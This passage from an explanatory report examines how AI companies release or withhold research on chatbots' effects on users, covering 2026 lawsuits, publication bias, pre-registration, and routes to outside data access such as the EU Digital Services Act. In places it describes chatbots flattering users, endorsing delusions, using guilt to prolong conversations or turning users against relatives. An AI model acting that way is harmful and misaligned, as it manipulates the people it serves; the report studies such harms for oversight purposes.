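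Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's approach, arguing that OpenAI deploys AI and so has a responsibility to build solutions as well as describe problems. That approach would make the release of a finding depend on whether OpenAI had something reassuring to say with it, though it may be a sensible way to run a company. The team's chief also reported to the executive in charge of global affairs. Meanwhile, the team had published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

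Gizmodo links these departures to that of Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. In his own, milder account, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage writes that the publishing constraints had "become too much", but also that some constraints in industry are reasonable and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. He also gives other reasons for leaving, including a wish to be less biased, and doesn't say which mattered most.

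Together, the reports are fairly good evidence that some OpenAI researchers felt unable to publish what they wanted, but they rely heavily on anonymous sources and one internal message, and they don't identify a finished study that OpenAI blocked. They also aren't about users' well-being, and OpenAI published unflattering results on that subject in the same year.

### The cases of 2026

The main legal case of 2026 about chatbots and well-being began in October, when at least eight US states sued OpenAI. They allege that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026).

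Alleging deception is different from alleging that OpenAI hid a study, and journalists and courts do not appear to have found an equivalent of Project Mercury at an AI company. The lawsuits might change that. Mercury came to light because Meta had to hand over internal documents, and according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), several states had already sent OpenAI a subpoena in June. Documents from these cases could reveal unpublished findings about users, or show that OpenAI had few to publish.

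Departing staff are another source, but in 2026 they mostly gave general warnings. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, the lead author of the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, left Anthropic that month and wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). Neither is known to have accused their employer of hiding research on users. Hitzig's concern is still relevant, because a company has more to lose by publishing a finding that heavy use harms people when heavy use brings in advertising money.

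Staff may also become less willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They then wrote a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they said its handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute and is about the safety of advanced AI, not users' well-being, but the same fear could keep employees from telling reporters about results like HH's.

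### Findings that companies published against their own interest

Both leading companies have published results that a purely self-serving company would have withheld. Sharma and colleagues reported that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment, and OpenAI and MIT reported that heavier ChatGPT use was linked to worse outcomes.

Anthropic also released the instructions it gave its classifiers, so readers can check what a figure means. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could tell that its finding about users asking for verdicts is partly true by definition. But readers can't learn from the instructions whether the company also tried other classifiers and dropped them.

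These publications show that companies release some unfavourable findings, but they are much weaker evidence of what remains unpublished. Suppose two companies each have ten unfavourable findings, nine mild and one severe. One publishes all ten, and the other publishes only the nine mild ones. An outsider who doesn't know the totals couldn't tell which company is withholding something.

The published findings are also ones that a company can disclose without serious damage to its business. Claude's low rate of severe reality distortion is worrying but doesn't discredit the whole product. Candour can benefit a company too, especially one that wants a reputation for safety. It would be unfair to fault Anthropic for this, since the information is valuable whatever the motive, but a company might not publish a result that threatened its main source of revenue.

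### Why the most open company can look the worst

Suppose two companies' chatbots each mislead one user in 1,000, but only one company measures and publishes the rate. Only that company will appear in a headline about misled users, and better measurement will make it look worse. If its classifier improves from catching 50% of cases to catching 90%, its published rate will rise by 80% even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

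Anthropic's study led to a headline in The Decoder about users who called Claude "daddy" and "master", although the article describes these cases as rare. PolitiFact's coverage of Adam Raine's death also cited OpenAI's own earlier finding that some users seemed to form emotional connections with the company's more humanlike chatbot. This coverage was legitimate journalism, but a company lawyer could easily conclude that it would have been safer not to do the research.

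A senior Meta data analyst made that argument to a Tennessee jury in August 2026. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports him saying that the company shouldn't release its user research because a famous leak had shown him it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". The risk is real, and some earlier coverage of OpenAI's figures included bad arithmetic. But secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting the company's own misinterpretations, and a partial leak is more likely to mislead people than a full report.

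Readers comparing companies should treat a missing figure as unknown, not as zero. A company that has published nothing about distorted beliefs may have a safer chatbot than Claude or a much more dangerous one.

### What could make the record more complete

Medical researchers register many trials by filing a dated plan that states the question, the measures and the analysis before they see the results. AI companies could do the same for experiments on users' well-being. If a register listed the 20 surveys in the example above and the company published five, readers would know to ask about the other 15.

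Registering studies in advance works less well for deployment logs, because the conversations already exist. A company could try several analyses privately and register the one it liked. It could rule this out by registering a plan for conversations that haven't happened yet, such as those from the first week of the following March. Companies would also object that plans reveal future products, but an independent body could seal the details for a year and publish only the number of registered studies until then. Registration still can't make a company ask an awkward question.

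A promise to publish regardless of the result would deal with cases like Mercury more directly. The company could still explain why it considers a pilot unreliable, and a two-page note with the design, the numbers and the flaws would be enough. But managers might approve fewer studies if they knew every result would come out. So I think the promise needs to come with a short list of questions every large provider has to study, such as how often its chatbot endorses delusions and whether heavy users become more dependent.

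Fixed reporting dates would remove much of companies' freedom to choose when they publish. If OpenAI had published its rates of distress every quarter from the start of 2025, readers could compare the months before and after GPT-5. The measures would have to stay the same, which is difficult when classifiers improve, but a company can run the old and new classifiers on the same sample once and report both results. A fixed list of measures also gives companies a reason to improve only what is on it. A chatbot could stop endorsing delusions but start using guilt to keep people talking, and the quarterly figures would improve if they tracked only the first behavior.

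None of these measures deals well with rare, severe cases, which disappear in averages. Moore and colleagues propose adverse event reports like those used in medicine, where doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. The 28 behaviours the team defined for its study of delusional conversations could give such reports a common vocabulary.

Journalists and clinicians can provide evidence of harm that doesn't depend on a company's willingness to publish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

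Like the logs of the 19 harmed users, these reports can't show how common a problem is, and a single news story could double their number in a week. They would be most useful for prompting further work. If 30 families described the same pattern, the company could search its logs for that pattern and publish how often it occurs.

Voluntary reporting would put the most open company at a disadvantage, so all large providers should have the same reporting duties. Lawmakers are paying attention to chatbots, with around 100 bills considered in US state legislatures in 2026 and 16 becoming law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

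## How can outsiders get data to check the companies' claims?

Even if the law required every large provider to report how often its chatbot endorses delusions, the companies would still do the counting. To check a figure, outsiders need some access to the data behind it. They can collect chats that users donate, but these include only what donors choose to share, and any other data has to come from the company.

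| Route | What the outsider sees | Who chooses the question | Who can stop publication | Can another team repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study (Facebook and Instagram, 2020) | Code and results, but no raw data on individuals | The academics, within limits set by the company | The company, on privacy or legal grounds | They can reanalyse released data but not rerun the experiments |
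| Invited evaluator | Internal models and some confidential evidence | The evaluator, if the company agrees | The company can withhold evidence but not conclusions | Only with the same access |
| Request under EU law | The data named in a regulator's request | The researcher, from a list of risks in the law | Nobody at the company, though the access terms can require confidentiality | Only after a new application |
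| Outsiders' code, run by the company | The output | The outsider, if the company agrees | The company, by holding back output | Only if the company runs the code again |

### The Facebook and Instagram election study

The best-documented joint study is about social media. In August 2020, Facebook (now Meta) announced the study, which would examine how its platforms affected people's political attitudes during the US election (Facebook, 2020). The academics Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers.

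Meta's help let the team run experiments that would be impossible in a laboratory. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, they studied 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, and randomly chose some to switch off their accounts for the last six weeks before the vote. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, they removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization or turnout.

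Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the research designs and the interpretation of the results. Meta's researchers handled the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it, but they never had individual users' data on their own computers.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed Meta's 2020 election research project, attending 350 online meetings and reading its emails, drafts and governing documents. Hendrix interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), after the project's first four papers came out. Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't think other companies should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

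Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as fully independent throughout. They seem to have been free to report what they found, but Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. Some academics wanted to invent features and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta refused. A chatbot company with the same power could let outsiders compare two existing versions of its chatbot but refuse to build a franker one, even though testing a franker one would show the most about flattery.

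The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders who have never seen a company's systems may not know which precise questions to ask.

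Meta also influenced the order of the papers. It recommended finishing the experiments on its platforms first, and its researchers had told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. They were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent. But the first four of a planned 17 papers led to many headlines that seemed to clear Facebook. Meta had also wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, one of its senior executives, before the papers appeared. It held the statement back only after Stroud and Tucker objected. In Wagner's view, the statement claimed more than the papers showed.

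A later dispute concerned an experiment that showed some users the newest posts first and left others with the ordinary feed, which an algorithm ranks. People with the newest-first feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources. But in a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, midway through the experiment. They estimated that these measures cut the misinformation in people's feeds by about a quarter. The experiment may therefore have compared the newest-first feed with an ordinary feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

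Facebook had spoken publicly about emergency measures at the time, and the comparison is still valid for those weeks, but it may be weak evidence about the feed in a normal month. Researchers who study chatbots could face the same problem, because a company can change a model's instructions overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They need a dated list of such changes as well as the data.

The University of Michigan announced the release of the project's data in *Data from Facebook, Instagram study on 2020 presidential election released* (2023), so other researchers can look for mistakes in the analysis. But they can't repeat the experiments without Meta. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, from CITAP, a research center at the University of North Carolina, argues that democratic oversight shouldn't depend on a negotiated invitation to elite American researchers.

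### METR's access to AI companies

AI companies have given more access to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, than to most outsiders. METR has used this access to study the risks from AI systems and the speed of AI development, not influence on users, but the terms of the access show what a company might accept.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and review confidential evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could decide which of the confidential evidence became public. METR says that no company had editorial control and that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

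METR has criticised a company that cooperates with it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey, including its sample size. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

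In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, but this is better than having to trust Anthropic alone, because METR saw the evidence and could tell readers that it was missing.

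Anthropic's reason for the redactions would be much weaker in a study of manipulation, because knowing how many users come to believe something false about a relative would hardly help a competitor build a more capable model. A company might still want to redact that number for fear of lawsuits, so an agreement should state the permitted reasons for redaction before the work begins.

### The right to request data under EU law

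Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data without an invitation from the company. It covers platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Only vetted researchers can request non-public data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Their research must concern a systemic risk, such as serious harm to people's mental well-being, so a study of manipulation by chatbots could qualify.

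The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base normally decides within 80 working days and sends any approved request to the company.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, allows this on two grounds: the company doesn't have access to the data, or sharing it would create significant risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal.

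The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include engagement histories and A/B test results. If these rules had applied to ChatGPT in 2025, a researcher could in principle have asked for the test results that favoured HH, but would have had to describe the data and justify the need for it when hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew of the test. Companies must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller in which the existing catalogues come across as highly superficial.

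A company can also slow the process down. If it disagrees with the regulator's ruling on its objection, it has five working days to propose mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days from that proposal to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. With the original 80, this makes 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting the objection itself. The regulator can shorten the wait by refusing to take part. Otherwise, by the time the researchers get their data, the company may have replaced the model or deleted the conversations under its normal retention rules.

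Early experience has been discouraging. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their team applied on the first possible day for TikTok data about the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Almost four months later, they learned that their application had failed on five of seven points. They work full-time at universities but hadn't proved that they were researchers, because some documents were in the wrong language. They now advise applicants to involve their university's legal, data protection and security staff from the start.

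Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One of the first came from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that wants to know how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI-written search summaries. Bruns reports that regulators had approved no applications by mid-September. An approved team may be unable to share its data, so other researchers would need their own approval to check its results.

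### Is any chatbot covered?

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reported its designation on 31 August 2026. The European Commission classified it as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). As of December 2026, researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 of the Act to make OpenAI hand over data.

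Even after January, it is unclear whether they can get ordinary conversations. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users, and that it doesn't always search the web when people chat with it. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the question isn't settled. The rules would probably apply if the person in the inheritance dispute asked ChatGPT to look up the law on wills, but might not if the person asked whether their brother ever cared about them.

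Some other rules require companies to monitor or report risks without giving researchers any logs. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies with the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, monitor their models after release and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. It defines harmful manipulation mainly as influence aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that turned thousands of people against their relatives in separate private conversations would fit this definition poorly. The code also provides for outside evaluators, who get access to the models but not to users' conversations.

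California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in danger or because the chatbot got better at detecting danger. As in Adam Raine's case, a count of referrals also doesn't show what else the chatbot wrote. The law doesn't require companies to report how often their chatbots manipulate people or make them dependent.

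### Privacy and the 20 million chats

Companies have a serious reason to be careful with conversations, because removing names doesn't make them anonymous. Suppose the person in the inheritance dispute mentions living in a town with 20,000 adults. If everyone loses their mother at some point in 60 years of adult life, about 28 people in the town will have lost theirs in any given month:

20,000 / (60 × 12) ≈ 28

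If the user also mentions being a nurse, and one adult in 50 is a nurse, about 0.6 people on average would match by chance. The user may well be the only match, and their brother would recognise the story from far fewer details.

Privacy was central to a dispute in the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. It offered to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

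By OpenAI's figure, fewer than 2,000 of the conversations were relevant, so its offer would have protected nearly everyone in the sample. But a search finds only conversations that match its terms, so outsiders also need a sample of the rest to check what it missed. This matters even more for manipulation than for copied newspaper articles, because a chatbot can turn someone against their brother without using any telltale phrase. Researchers who study manipulation can't use the publishers' sample, because the court's confidentiality rules keep it within the case.

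Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 put its users' chats up for sale along with the app. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that the opening offer was $10 million, from a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. The offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to change hands without asking users again. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In early December, another bid of more than $32 million won the auction, subject to court approval. Character.AI says user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

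People who confided in a Character.AI companion had no say in who would later own their conversations. Researchers who collect chats should therefore decide in advance when to delete them and what will happen to the data if their organisation closes.

Privacy is a less convincing reason to refuse researchers when a company already shares users' conversation data with advertisers. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine chatbot services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. Six of the nine websites disclosed material such as conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside firms, often with identifiers that could link it to a user. This suggests that companies could accept a university researcher working under much stricter controls, though it doesn't make sharing more data safe.

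### Secure environments and company-run code

One such control is a secure processing environment, a closed computer system in which researchers can analyse data without taking it away. Under the EU rules, either the company or a third party can run it. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the study.

In such an environment, researchers could read a few hundred flagged conversations and see how many of the flags are right, which Sharma and colleagues could not do. Some users' privacy would suffer, so the researchers should read as few conversations as they need and ask for consent where they can. Ideally, a third party would run the system, because a company that controls the login records could see which of its problems the researchers were investigating.

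The researchers would still have to trust that the company had supplied all the data it promised. Donated chats could provide a check. Suppose the environment is meant to contain every conversation from a certain month, but 5% are missing at random. If users have donated 100 conversations from that month, the chance that all of them are present is only 0.6%:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

This works only if the company does not know in advance who the donors are and the donors agree to let the researchers look for their chats.

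In the other compromise, outsiders write the code and the company runs it. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers worked in a similar way. This approach protects privacy better than a secure environment because no outsider sees the conversations. But outsiders have to trust the company to run the right code on the right sample and return all the results.

Technical measures can reduce the need for trust. Before receiving the code, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, a short string that would change if anyone altered the data. An auditor could then confirm that the company had used the same dataset, though the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the data were complete. To test that, outsiders could hold 200 scripted conversations about an invented town and check whether the code finds them all. Companies may be reluctant to allow this because the attack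 that Annamalai and colleagues simulated also relied on planted conversations.

Neither compromise lets outsiders start a new experiment. They could check the count of how often Claude agrees with angry siblings, but only Anthropic can randomly give some of those siblings a franker version of Claude.
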